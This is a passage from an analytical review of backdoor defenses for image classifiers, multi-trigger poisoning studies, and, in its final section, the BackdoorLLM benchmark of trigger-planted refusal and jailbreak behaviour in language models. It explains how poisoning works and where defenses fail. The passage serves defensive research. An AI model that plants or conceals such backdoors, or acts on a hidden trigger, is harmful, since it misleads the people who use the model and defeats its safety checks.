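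Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has two channels and covers two places, the object and the corner with the trigger. The student's channels respond with 3 and 1 to the object and with 0 and 5 to the corner, so its map is (10, 25), or (0.37, 0.93) after scaling. In the teacher, the response of 5 has shrunk to 2, so its map is (10, 4), or (0.93, 0.37). The loss therefore pushes the student's attention back to the object.

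However, the defender has only clean images, which may barely activate the trigger's channel. Li and colleagues argue that attention maps still help because they sum over all channels, so a backdoor neuron receives a training signal even when clean data do not activate it. This can only be partly right, because the derivative of $|F_i|^2$ is proportional to $F_i$, and a channel with zero activation on clean images therefore gets no signal from the map. The method needs the backdoor's channels to respond at least slightly to clean images.

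The experiments show that the second step helps, whatever the reason. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on small image classifiers. The experiments used images of German traffic signs for the reflection attack and CIFAR-10 for the other attacks.

| Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning only | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 17.18% | 4.77% |
| Trojan | 100% | 71.76% | 19.63% |
| Blend | 99.97% | 36.60% | 4.04% |
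| Turner's clean-label attack | 99.21% | 75.08% | 9.18% |
| SIG (clean-label) | 99.91% | 9.18% | 2.52% |
| Reflections | 95.16% | 14.38% | 3.18% |

The Trojan attack computes its trigger from a trained network. Average clean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%. With only 1% of the training data available, the average attack success rate was still 35.93% after NAD, so the defense depends on having enough clean examples.

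Turner's attack shows the benefit of distillation best, because fine-tuning alone left three quarters of the attack's effect intact. Against reflections, fine-tuning alone accounted for most of the defense's success. Fine-tuning had worked much less well in the reflection paper, but Liu's team had retrained only the last layer. The fine-tuning here appears to cover the whole network and included random crops, flips and blanked-out patches.

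The results may be better than a real defender could achieve, because Li and colleagues set $\beta$ separately for each attack, and a defender would not know which attack they faced. The paper suggests raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy drops too far. A defender could follow that rule, but the results in the table do not come from applying it uniformly.

NAD performed worse in later tests. Its average ASR was 7.22% in the original NAD paper, but 20.40% across the ten CIFAR-10 attacks in the Anti-Backdoor Learning paper and 13.65% across the twelve in the Reconstructive Neuron Pruning paper. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) also describe the ASR remaining after NAD as non-negligible. They attribute this to NAD comparing attention maps without using the relations between maps of different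 orders, and report that their own method reduces ASR by up to 94.85% more. They were promoting a competing method and that figure is the best case, but NAD's designers also reported higher ASRs for it in their own later papers.

### Unlearning the examples that the model learns first

Yige Li and the same five colleagues as before, now at Xidian, Copenhagen, Illinois, Sony AI and Deakin, designed Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) for a defender who trains the model but cannot trust the data. They assume that a model learns poisoned examples unusually fast and that the poison is tied to one target class.

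The first 20 of 100 passes through the data (epochs) serve to find some of the poison. If $\ell$ is the loss on one example, training minimises the average of

$$\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5.$$

Training proceeds as usual while an example's loss is above 0.5. Once the loss falls below 0.5, the sign flips and training raises it again. Ordinary examples therefore stay near 0.5, where the model gives the correct label a probability of about 61%. Li and colleagues argue that poisoned examples still fall below 0.5 because their loss drops so much faster.

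The defender then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which should be nearly all poisoned. The model trains normally on the full dataset for 60 epochs to regain accuracy, and presumably learns the backdoor as well. In the last 20 epochs, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{D}_c}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{D}_b}[\ell],$$

where $\hat{D}_b$ is the isolated 1% and $\hat{D}_c$ the rest. The minus sign makes the model worse at giving the isolated examples their labels, which breaks the link between trigger and target class.

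The sign flip is important for finding the poisoned images. In a BadNets test with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it raised the share of isolated images that were actually poisoned from 26% to 100%. Unlearning was also far more effective than deletion. When the researchers removed the isolated 1% of the dataset and retrained from scratch, the other 9% that was poisoned still produced an attack success rate of 100%. ABL, which unlearns the isolated images instead, reduced it to 3.04%.

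ABL reduced the average ASR of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.73% to 7.69%. It reduced Turner's clean-label attack from 99.83% to 0%, and SIG from 99.46% to 0.09%. Blend was harder to defend against, with an ASR of 16.23% after ABL. Li and colleagues did not test reflection attacks.

### Does fast learning depend on wrong labels?

Poisoned examples with wrong labels are likely to behave as ABL assumes, because only the trigger connects them to their labels. A model can fit a picture of a frog labelled "aeroplane" only by learning the trigger, and a strong trigger is easy to learn. A correctly labelled poisoned picture also has ordinary content that matches its label, so a model can fit it easily without relying much on the trigger.

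The toy logistic model used earlier illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that early in training, the content of an ordinary target-class image gives a score of 1, so its loss is 0.31. A poisoned image without noise has the same content, and if the trigger has reached a weight of only 0.2, its loss is 0.26. This small difference could easily be lost in the variation among clean images, some of which the model learns faster than others. Now suppose that the attacker's noise lowers the content score to −1. The trigger's weight grows faster, but the poisoned image starts with a loss of 1.31 and is among the slowest examples to learn until the weight exceeds 2, when its loss falls below the ordinary image's.

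In Li and colleagues' plots, the average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones for all nine attacks they examined. For six attacks, the loss on poisoned images was close to zero after two epochs. The three exceptions were SIG, a feature-collision attack, and a latent backdoor. The first two use correct labels. Turner's attack also uses correct labels, but it was among the six whose loss fell quickly.

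These plots show clean-label attacks under favourable conditions, though, because Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, or 5,000 images, which is the size of one class. If the labels were correct, the trigger appeared on every image in the target class and on no others. Turner's team had found that a model relies completely on the trigger in that case.

An additional experiment with 1% poisoning is more informative because it alters 500 images, a tenth of the target class. The two clean-label attacks were much weaker than the others at this poisoning rate, but ABL still removed them.

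| Attack | Labels | ASR before | ASR after ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | Correct | 62.13% | 0.01% |
| Turner's attack | Correct | 54.39% | 0% |
| BadNets | Changed | 99.52% | 3.01% |
| Trojan | Changed | 97.11% | 3.16% |
| Blend | Changed | 99.48% | 8.58% |
| Dynamic | Changed | 99.87% | 13.36% |

(The Dynamic attack generates a different trigger for each image.)

In *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023) poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, averaged each example's training loss over the first 20 epochs, and measured how well that average separated poisoned images from clean ones. The AUC, which is 50% for guessing, was 97.42% for SIG and 90.86% for Turner's attack, both of which are clean-label. For attacks that change labels, it was 85.64% with BadNets and 56.66% with WaNet. Correct labels therefore do not make the assumption fail. A faint trigger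 that is hard to learn seems to be a bigger problem, even when the labels are wrong.

An attack success rate of 0% or 0.01% after the defense is also a little suspicious. The clean model had an accuracy of 89.12%, so if its errors were spread evenly, it would assign about 1.2% of images from other classes to the target class even without a backdoor. The lower rate suggests that ABL has taught the model to treat the trigger as evidence against the target class. This is harmless in a test that leaves out images from the target class, but an attacker might be able to add the trigger to such images to make the model misclassify them.

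None of this shows that ABL would work on the 2020 video attack, which poisons far less data. ABL assumes that it isolates a much smaller share of the data than was poisoned. If it isolated one percent of the UCF-101 training set, that would be about 95 videos, of which at most 30 could be poisoned. The other 65 or so would be clean, and unlearning them would damage the model. If most of those clean videos came from the target class, which has only 71, the model would learn to reject nearly every example of someone applying eye makeup. A defender could isolate fewer videos but would have to know how few. The I3D model had also been pretrained on Kinetics, so it might fit many clean videos as quickly as the poisoned ones.

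### Measuring how little of an image the model needs

Huang and colleagues, three at Melbourne and Ma at Fudan, published Cognitive Distillation in January 2023. They assume that a backdoor prediction depends on a suspiciously small part of the input. To find that part, they search for the smallest mask $m$, with values between 0 and 1, that preserves the model's output for an image $x$:

$$\min_m \|f(x) - f(x_{cp})\|_1 + \alpha\|m\|_1 + \beta\, TV(m), \qquad x_{cp} = x \odot m + (1-m)\odot\delta.$$

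The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Where the mask is 1, the original pixel stays, and where it is 0, a random colour $\delta$ replaces it. The first term keeps the model's output the same, the second makes the mask small, and the third ($TV$, total variation) penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values. The researchers draw a new random colour at each of 100 steps, because if they painted the removed pixels black, the search would mark the trigger's black squares as unimportant.

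In a clean image, the mask usually covers much of the main object, while in an image with a small patch it picks out the patch. More surprisingly, the masks were also small for eight attacks whose triggers cover the whole picture. Huang and colleagues cut these triggers in the training data down to the parts inside the masks, about 40% of the image. The attacks worked about as well as before, so the model had evidently used only part of each trigger.

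The resulting detector adds up the values of the mask and flags the image if the total is unusually low. Across twelve attacks, six network types and three image datasets, its average AUC on training data was 96.45%, compared with 84.62% for the best of five earlier methods. On CIFAR-10, it was 98.75% for Turner's clean-label attack and 96.91% for SIG. On test images, these AUCs fell to 85.31% and 90.90%. Huang and colleagues cite the reflection attack but did not test it.

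The detector cannot distinguish a planted pattern from a natural one that is equally simple. Huang and colleagues take advantage of this in a study of celebrity photographs, where small masks revealed that a gender classifier relied heavily on blond hair and heavy makeup. But a defender who deleted every image with a small mask would also delete some unpoisoned ones.

Of the four defenses, this one is probably the best suited to the 2020 video trigger. That trigger fills 0.8% of the frame, so a mask that isolated it would be tiny. It also wouldn't matter whether the model had learned the trigger from poisoned data or was responding to it as a test-time adversarial pattern, because the mask only shows what the prediction depends on. But someone would have to extend the mask through time and check that ordinary videos don't produce small masks too, which might well happen when a network recognises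 an action from one object, such as a violin.

### Forgetting the clean task to expose the backdoor

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), from May 2023, is the first of the four with Yu-Gang Jiang as an author, and the only one with two authors at Fudan. Its other authors were at Xidian, Copenhagen, Sony AI and Illinois. Yige Li and colleagues again assume that the defender has a finished model and a few clean images, 500 in most experiments. They also assume that different neurons handle the clean task and the backdoor, although they allow for some overlap.

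The defender first makes the model worse on the clean images, by changing its parameters $\theta$ to increase the loss:

$$\max_\theta \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta), y)].$$

This stops when accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing. The images contain no trigger, so the process mainly damages neurons that the clean task uses. The defender then freezes the damaged parameters $\hat\theta$, gives each filter a multiplier between 0 and 1, and adjusts only these multipliers $m$ to recover accuracy:

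$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(f(x; m \odot \hat\theta), y)].$$

Filters whose multipliers fall close to zero are the suspects. The defender goes back to the original, undamaged model and removes them there.

Li and colleagues explain that the recovery step has too little freedom to restore the clean neurons fully, so the network reuses the backdoor's neurons to compensate. They also report that the damaged model tends to assign every clean image to the backdoor's target class, so a simpler explanation may be that turning down the filters that push towards that class is the quickest way to recover accuracy.

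Their tests on CIFAR-10 show that both steps are necessary. Each cell gives ASR, then clean accuracy.

| Procedure | BadNets | Turner's clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% / 93.40% | 100% / 94.84% |
| Damage, then prune without recovery | 0% / 40.5% | 0.44% / 11.82% |
| Recovery and pruning, without damage | 100% / 93.39% | 100% / 93.84% |
| Full method | 0.20% / 92.22% | 8.87% / 91.92% |

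Removing 41 neurons was enough to counter BadNets, but Turner's attack required removing 103. Across twelve attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 96.34% to 5.03%, while clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points. SIG's success rate fell from 90.86% to 0.43% on CIFAR-10, but only from 73.78% to 15.20% on a set of larger photographs. The paper again cites reflection attacks but doesn't test them.

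Two of the reported weaknesses matter for a clean-label attack on video. RNP has trouble when attackers poison 1% of the data or less, because the backdoor's neurons are then harder to tell from the others, and the video attack poisons only about 0.3%. With 250 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, pruning removed a BadNets backdoor but reduced clean accuracy to 56.32%. (The paper gives the poisoning rate as 0.05%, but 250 of 50,000 images is 0.5%.)

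The method's other weakness is that it sometimes did worse with more clean images. With 5,000 instead of 500, clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% for both Turner's attack and the Dynamic attack. Li and colleagues suspect that the model's features for these triggers resemble its ordinary features, so the method removes both. The universal adversarial trigger should cause the same problem, because Zhao's team designed it to produce features of the target class.

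### Did the attack research shape the designs?

All four defenses treat a backdoor as an unusually simple route from input to target class. In their later study of several triggers at once, Yige Li and colleagues call such a route a shortcut, and argue that most defenses, including NAD and RNP, fail when there are many of them. If the group's attack research led it to this shortcut assumption, four things should be true:

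1. The same people worked on the attacks and the defenses.
2. They tested the defenses on their own attacks.
3. They turned something they had observed in attacks into a design assumption.
4. They would have designed different defenses without the attack research.

The attacks and defenses share some authors. Ma co-wrote all of them. Three of the four people behind Cognitive Distillation (Ma, Sarah Erfani and James Bailey) had also worked on the time-series attack, and Bailey had worked on the video and reflection attacks as well. But Yige Li, who led three of the defenses, did not co-write any of those attacks, and Shihao Zhao, who led the video attack, did not co-write any of the defenses. Ideas could easily have passed between the two lines of work through the people they shared, but the overlap doesn't show that this happened.

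The tests provide much less support.

| Defense | Authors shared with the 2020 video paper | Cites the video attack | Attacks tested | Group's own attacks tested | Tests on video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | Ma | No | 6 | Reflections | No |
| ABL | Ma | Yes | 10 | None | No |
| Cognitive Distillation | Ma, Bailey | Yes | 12 | None | No |
| RNP | Ma, Jiang | No | 12 | None | No |

One of the 40 attacks in the table, counting repeats, is the group's own. BadNets, Trojan, Blend, SIG and Turner's attack appear in all four papers. Other researchers designed all five, and they are standard choices in the field. The defense papers that cite the video attack mention it only as one of several examples of adversarial or clean-label triggers. The NAD paper cites the group's 2019 query attack on video models but not the backdoor attack.

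Even the reflection attack seems to have been less familiar to the group than one would expect. The NAD paper classifies it as clean-label, which is how Liu's team ran it, but the ABL paper, by the same six authors later that year, lists it as dirty-label.

The evidence is best for the third condition, that an observation became an assumption. ABL starts from a property of attacks. Its designers plotted how fast models learned poisoned and clean examples, then built the method around the difference. But they made this observation while developing the defense, and on other people's attacks. NAD assumes that the trigger attracts a network's attention, and Liu's team had used attention maps in the reflection paper. However, Li and colleagues took their attention-map formulas from earlier work on distillation by Zagoruyko and Komodakis.

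Cognitive Distillation has the closest link to the group's earlier research. In their 2021 study of class-wise patterns, Zhao, Ma, Bailey and their co-authors also searched for a small mask that preserves a prediction, and concluded that a very small but highly predictive pattern can be a sign of a backdoor. Cognitive Distillation applies almost the same idea to single images. But Huang and colleagues mention the 2021 study only in a list of methods for interpreting networks. They compare their formula in detail with three methods from outside the group. One of these, Neural Cleanse, also relies mainly on a mask and a penalty on the mask's size, and was published two years before the 2021 study.

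The attack research had a clearer effect on how the group ran its tests. Both the ABL and the Cognitive Distillation papers turn off data augmentation when they train backdoored models, and both cite the reflection paper's finding that augmentation weakens attacks. Turning it off makes the backdoors stronger, and the ABL paper argues that models learn stronger backdoors faster, which makes them easier to find. A test with augmentation, which most people use when they train image models, might therefore be harder for ABL.

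There is no direct evidence for the last condition, that the defenses would otherwise have been different. Showing why the researchers chose one design over another would take early drafts or their own recollections. The best indirect test is whether the defenses handle the distinctive features of the group's attacks, such as correct labels in small classes, very few poisoned examples, and a trigger that already resembles the target class to a network. The defenses mostly don't handle these features. Li and colleagues list low poisoning rates as a weakness of RNP, and ABL needs the poison to exceed the share it isolates.

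The designs seem not to account for one finding from the video attack. In 2020, Zhao's team reported that Neural Cleanse missed their backdoor, and explained that its search had found similarly effective patterns for other classes. This was an early warning that a backdoor doesn't always make its target class unusually easy to reach. Ma, Bailey and Jiang all co-wrote that paper, but none of the four defense papers discusses the problem.

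Most of this is better explained by the group's use of methods and benchmarks shared across the field than by its attack research. NAD extends ordinary fine-tuning with a known form of distillation. ABL's first stage gave results similar to those of the flooding loss, which other researchers had invented to prevent overfitting. RNP belongs to a series of pruning methods. The defenses also drew on each other. RNP's designers cite NAD for the idea that the clean and backdoor tasks are largely independent, and Huang's team improved ABL by using their masks to choose which examples to unlearn.

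One of those earlier pruning methods is a better example of an attack that led to a defense. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) pruned the neurons least active on clean inputs until accuracy dropped too far. This reduced a backdoor's success rate from 99% to 0% in a face-recognition network, from 77% to 13% in a speech network and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign network. Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had also written BadNets, in which they found that their own attack produced neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. The pruning defense was built to remove such neurons. *Fine-Pruning* also describes how an attacker who expected pruning could get around it. None of the four later papers connects a defense to one of the group's own attacks as directly.

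### Distillation on a video classifier

The four papers test only images, so the best evidence on video comes from outside the group. Li and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University, who designed the frequency trigger, applied NAD to SlowFast models trained on UCF-101 with 20% of the data poisoned and relabelled. The table compares their results with NAD's results on CIFAR-10 from the RNP paper. The CIFAR-10 tests covered three of the same attacks and WaNet, and used 1% of the training data as clean examples.

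| Trigger | Video: ASR before | Video: ASR after NAD | Images: ASR after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.6% | 98.3% | 1.20% |
| SIG | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.64% |
| WaNet | 95.3% | 2.1% | 17.46% |
| FTrojan | 83.4% | 1.2% | not tested |

On video, NAD's results were almost the reverse of its results on images. It barely affected the two triggers it had handled best on CIFAR-10 and nearly eliminated WaNet, which it had handled worst. The Pennsylvania team lists only WaNet and FTrojan as effectively countered by NAD, not Blend or the team's own frequency trigger.

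The small amount of clean data may be part of the reason. Five percent of CIFAR-10 is 250 images per class, but 5% of UCF-101 is fewer than five videos per class, which is very little for training either a teacher or a student. The distillation strength, $\beta$, may also matter, since NAD's designers had adjusted it for each attack on small image networks. All the triggers in this test came with changed labels, so the test doesn't show how well NAD would work against a clean-label attack on video.

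Even in the two successes, distillation may have contributed little. In this team's tests, the unlearning repair that accompanies Neural Cleanse, which also continues training on correctly labelled videos, nearly eliminated the same two backdoors but left much more of the others in place. Perhaps almost any further training would remove these two backdoors. Testing plain fine-tuning would have settled the question. The original NAD paper included that comparison, but the Pennsylvania team does not list fine-tuning among its repairs.

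## How multi-trigger attacks changed the evaluation of defenses

When the group tested its four defenses, each backdoored model contained one kind of trigger from one attacker. But several attackers could independently poison the same popular dataset. In *Multi-Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) put ten triggers into the same training data and retested eight defenses. They revised the study in October 2025 and retitled it *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*. They cite earlier work in which $60 was enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images from the web.

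### What the shortcut assumption says

Write $s(y)$ for the size of the smallest pattern that makes a model assign most inputs from other classes to class $y$. In its strictest form, the shortcut assumption has three parts:

1. One class $t$ is much easier to reach than any other, so $s(t)$ is far below every other $s(y)$.
2. The trigger reaches that class through neurons or features that clean inputs hardly use.
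3. A defender can therefore remove this route with little loss of clean accuracy.

Defenses depend on different properties of the backdoor. Neural Cleanse requires one class to stand out from the others. Pruning methods such as RNP require the backdoor to have its own neurons, and NAD requires a short round of fine-tuning to weaken the link between the trigger and the model's output more than it weakens the rest of the model.

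Comparing classes is less reliable when several of them are targets. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a single target class with a very small pattern had an anomaly index of 4.4. Suppose instead that attackers have planted triggers for five of the ten classes. These five need patterns of sizes 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the other five need sizes 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. The median size is 33 and the median distance from it is 30.5, so the class with the smallest pattern has an index of only 1.0, and no class reaches the threshold of 2.

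If all the triggers lead to the same class, that class still stands out. But the backdoor could be harder to remove, because a defender who disables one trigger may leave nine others working.

### Ten triggers side by side

The ten triggers came from earlier papers. OnePixel, BadNets (a small checkerboard) and Trojan each alter a small area. Blend adds noise to the whole image, SIG adds a wave, WaNet warps the image, Smooth and Nash restyle it, and Dynamic generates a different trigger for each image. Adv combines adversarial noise with a checkerboard like the one in BadNets.

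Li and colleagues combined triggers in three ways. In parallel poisoning, each attacker alters a separate set of images, and the model trains on all of them together. In sequential poisoning, the attackers take turns, and the model trains for ten more epochs after each turn. In hybrid poisoning, one attacker puts several triggers in the same image.

The multi-trigger attacks also used three labelling modes. All2One gives every poisoned image the same target label. All2All relabels each poisoned image as the next class, so class 3 becomes class 4 and the last class becomes the first. All2Random chooses the target at random. The paper doesn't specify whether the choice is made per image or per trigger, but some triggers succeed nearly 100% of the time in this mode, which is possible only if each trigger keeps a single target.

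The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) of the ten triggers after parallel poisoning of CIFAR-10. The averages cover two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2) and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

| Share of training set poisoned (per trigger) | All2One | All2All | All2Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (1%) | 98.50% | 88.04% | 86.40% |
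| 1% (0.1%) | 82.93% | 38.43% | 65.67% |
| 0.5% (0.05%) | 63.99% | 15.39% | 41.16% |
| 0.2% (0.02%) | 33.25% | 2.97% | 23.28% |

At the highest rate, ten backdoors can clearly coexist in one model, and clean accuracy hardly differs between the rows. All2All is the hardest to plant with few images. Li and colleagues suspect that its rotating labels interfere with each other. A related reason may be that the model has to recognise the original class before it can output the next one. An All2All trigger therefore doesn't let the model ignore the image's content, and no trigger in this mode sends all inputs to one class.

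Two triggers fell well below the All2Random average. BadNets succeeded only 51.61% of the time and Adv only 41.76%, while the other eight triggers were all above 88%. The BadNets and Adv rates add up to between 90% and 96% on each of the four architectures. Both triggers contain the checkerboard, so the model probably learned from two attackers to associate much the same pattern with two different classes, and predicted one or the other. Li and colleagues say only that other triggers may easily influence fixed patterns. Because of this overlap, the study may have tested nine distinct triggers rather than ten.

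In All2One, by contrast, the triggers can reinforce each other. The study also reports results for each trigger alone on ResNet-18, which can be compared with the ResNet-18 results from parallel poisoning. The averages for the combined attack are calculated from the published figures for the individual triggers.

| Poisoned images per trigger | Average ASR, alone | Average ASR, together | BadNets, alone | BadNets, together |
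|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98.3% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 72.1% | 78.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 41.8% | 66.5% | 11.3% | 100% |
| 10 | 18.9% | 49.7% | 1.1% | 99.3% |

With ten poisoned images, the checkerboard trigger was ineffective on its own but worked almost every time when combined with other triggers. The ten Adv images carry a similar checkerboard with the same label, and other triggers may also contribute to the increase. However, WaNet's attack success rate with 50 images fell from 97.8% on its own to 76.0% when combined with the other triggers.

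### Overwriting and cross-activation

Sequential poisoning, by contrast, weakened almost every earlier trigger, an effect Li and colleagues call overwriting. OnePixel's attack success rate was 91.85% when it was the only trigger, but fell to 40.95% after they added BadNets and to 2.48% after they added Trojan.

The printed formulas make the overwriting hard to interpret. In them, the first attacker's images stay in the dataset when the second attacker arrives. Yet OnePixel lost more than half its effect at that point, even though it had coexisted with nine other triggers in the parallel test. If the researchers actually dropped the earlier poison at each stage, the overwriting might be the ordinary forgetting that occurs when a network continues training on different data.

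Cross-activation means that one trigger sets off a backdoor planted with another. After the model had learned the BadNets trigger, the Trojan pattern also produced the target class 100% of the time. The researchers don't report testing the Trojan pattern on a clean model, which they would need to do to show that the backdoor caused this. But the Trojan attack succeeded only 1.31% of the time with ten poisoned images, so the pattern probably has little effect on a clean model. The Blend trigger also produced the target class 100% of the time on the BadNets model, but the Blend attack succeeded 84.97% of the time with ten poisoned images, which doesn't support the same conclusion about its pattern.

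Li and colleagues attribute cross-activation, in which one attack's trigger activates another's backdoor, to similar pixel distributions. They found that the Trojan trigger activates the Dynamic backdoor 93.66% of the time and the Dynamic trigger activates the Trojan backdoor 79.18% of the time, and they note that both triggers come from optimisation. The video attack's universal adversarial trigger does too, so a defender might want to know whether it also activates other backdoors. The study doesn't include that trigger.

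The hybrid trigger, which combined BadNets, Dynamic, Nash and WaNet, succeeded at least 90% of the time. At the end of training, Nash alone activated the backdoor 52.86% of the time and WaNet alone 21.37%. Stacking order has minimal impact according to the main text, but according to the appendix it can change how well the individual triggers work.

### What the defenses left behind

Li and colleagues retested four methods that detect backdoored models: Neural Cleanse, UMD, MM-BD and the unlearning step of RNP. All four worked well on All2One models. Their detection scores fell by nearly 50% on All2All models and nearly 40% on All2Random models, and none identified the target labels in either case. RNP's unlearning step did best throughout.

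This fits the shortcut assumption closely. The detectors still worked when all ten triggers had the same target class, but failed when the triggers had different target classes. If each of ten triggers is randomly assigned one of ten classes, about six or seven classes will be targets on average, so the targets no longer stand out from the other classes.

The researchers also tested four methods of removing backdoors, each with 500 clean images. Besides fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, they used Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which removes neurons that are especially sensitive to small changes in their parameters. The table gives the average ASR that remained after parallel poisoning of 10% of CIFAR-10. (The averages come from the individual results, because three of the printed averages are off by up to about two points.)

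| Defense | All2One | All2All | All2Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 82.4% | 87.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 78.7% | 68.2% | 86.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 65.1% | 64.3% | 80.1% |
| NAD | 30.8% | 53.5% | 62.9% |
| ANP | 9.7% | 67.5% | 79.1% |

The group's distillation method, NAD, did best in the two harder modes, but more than half of the triggered images were still misclassified as the attackers intended. Accuracy on clean images fell from about 93–94% to 85–87%. In All2One, NAD reduced the attack success rate to 12.91% for BadNets and 47.60% for SIG. It had reduced those rates to 1.20% and 0.64% in the RNP paper's single-trigger tests, which used the same amount of clean data.

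According to the same study's summary of results, no removal method can fully remove any of the ten triggers. That claim is too strong for the All2One mode, where ANP reduced the attack success rate to 0% for OnePixel, 1.10% for BadNets and Smooth, and 2.20% for Trojan. ANP did much worse in the other two modes, which suggests that the variety of targets is a bigger problem for it than the number of triggers.

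The study can't fully separate these two causes, because it doesn't test the defenses against a single trigger in each of the three labelling modes. An All2All backdoor with one trigger might be just as hard to remove as one with ten, since even one trigger depends on the features the model uses for clean images. The comparison with NAD's earlier results is suggestive, but the models in the two papers may have been trained and poisoned differently.

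Li and colleagues did not test how well RNP removes backdoors. They used only its unlearning step, to detect backdoored models, and so reported no ASR after pruning. RNP's poor detection results outside All2One do not show how much of each backdoor the complete method would remove.

### A stricter test for defenses

The study's results imply that researchers should test a defense against several triggers at once, at low and high poisoning rates, on several architectures and in different labelling modes. For example, a defense that works on All2One can fail on All2All, and at low poisoning rates a trigger that looks harmless alone can be very effective alongside others.

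Li and colleagues applied this standard more fully to attacks than to defenses. They tested attacks at four poisoning rates but tested removal only with 10% of the data poisoned. On a vision transformer, they tested only fine-tuning, because the other methods target convolutional networks. Fine-tuning left an average ASR of 82.19% to 98.87% in All2One, depending on the learning rate. These averages can obscure large differences between attacks, since one setting reduced Nash's ASR from 98.90% to 1.54% but left that of BadNets at 100%.

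Lower poisoning rates would have been a useful test for RNP, which has a known weakness at low rates, and would have been closer to the rate in the 2020 video attack.

### The missing clean-label case

Li and colleagues changed the label of every poisoned image in the multi-trigger study to make the comparison fair, but this removes the main difficulty of the 2020 video attack, which was to work with correct labels. They also changed labels when they used SIG and Turner's adversarial noise, although the original attacks keep labels correct.

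The Adv trigger comes from Turner, Tsipras and Mądry's work and is different from the similarly named universal adversarial trigger of Zhao and colleagues. Turner's noise weakens an image's content, while Zhao's optimisation computes the trigger pattern itself. Weakening the content is much less necessary when an attacker changes the labels, because the content then already belongs to a different class from the label. The first version of the multi-trigger study cites the group's reflection attack but not its video attack, and tests neither.

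Some of its results still help explain why a fixed patch failed on UCF-101. A checkerboard trigger on 25 relabelled CIFAR-10 images succeeded only 11.3% of the time, so changed labels alone don't guarantee a working backdoor. SIG succeeded 91.09% of the time with the same number of images.

The patch did even worse on larger photographs. Li and colleagues used 20 ImageNet classes with 26,000 training images and five of the triggers, after failing to reproduce the rest. They poisoned 1% of the images, or about 52 per trigger if divided equally. The table gives the All2One results on ResNet-50.

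| Trigger | ASR with 1% poisoned | ASR with 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 6.2% | 90.2% |
| Trojan | 6.7% | 18.6% |
| Blend | 38.2% | 92.4% |
| SIG | 50.9% | 73.1% |
| Nash | 52.0% | 92.1% |

With about 50 relabelled images, the checkerboard reached 100% on CIFAR-10 but not on these photographs, where triggers that cover the whole image worked better. This supports both the 2020 paper's claim that high resolution makes patches harder to learn and Hammoud's objection that the paper tested only patches. The support is limited because the model and the number of classes also changed, and Li and colleagues don't give the patch size. The result also makes it more likely that 30 relabelled videos with a fixed patch would have failed on UCF-101, though nobody in this debate has reported that experiment.

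A clean-label version of the study would need different labelling modes. All2All is impossible with correct labels, because the attacker has to give images of one class the label of the next. But ten attackers could each choose a different target class. On UCF-101, they would alter about 30 videos in each of ten classes, or roughly 3% of the training set in total. Ten targets would be harder to find with Neural Cleanse than one, but spectral signatures examines each class separately, so there would still be only one trigger to detect in each.

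Several clean-label triggers for the same class would have to share its 101 videos. Three attackers who each poisoned a different set of 30 would leave only 11 clean, so about 89% of the class would be poisoned. Zhao's attack became much weaker when that share exceeded 70%.

### A benchmark for language models

Several of the same researchers next built benchmarks, which are shared collections of attacks, models and tests. Yige Li, by then at Singapore Management University, led the work on *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), with Ma as a co-author. *BackdoorLLM* tested eight attacks on six large language models and was presented as the first comprehensive benchmark of its kind. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, calls it one of the first.

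Five of the attacks poison the training data by adding a trigger to prompts and changing the responses. Target behaviours include refusal, where the trigger makes the model decline harmless requests, and jailbreaking, where the trigger makes it answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

The benchmark reports how the original model responds with and without the trigger, a measurement missing from the 2020 video paper. Without this control, some results would look far more impressive. On Mistral-7B, the BadNets attack produced a jailbreak 89.80% of the time, but the original model already complied 83.21% of the time when the trigger was present. On LLaMA-2-7B, the same attack raised the rate from 26.32% to 87.88%.

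One of the five attacks, MTBA, uses several trigger words, an idea from the multi-trigger study. It was no harder to counter than the others. The table compares MTBA with the single-word BadNets attack on LLaMA-2-7B and also shows the average jailbreaking rate across all five attacks.

| Defense | Refusal: one trigger word | Refusal: several trigger words | Jailbreaking: average of five attacks |
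|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.50% | 89.90% | 84.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 70.11% | 62.50% | 83.82% |
| Quantization | 97.92% | 93.16% | 83.03% |
| Pruning | 22.00% | 32.50% | 85.66% |
| Altered decoding | 21.47% | 18.32% | 83.57% |
| CleanGen | 0.13% | 0.11% | 42.22% |
| CROW | 11.65% | 5.88% | 85.62% |

(Quantization stores the model's parameters with less precision. Altered decoding changes how the model picks its next word.)

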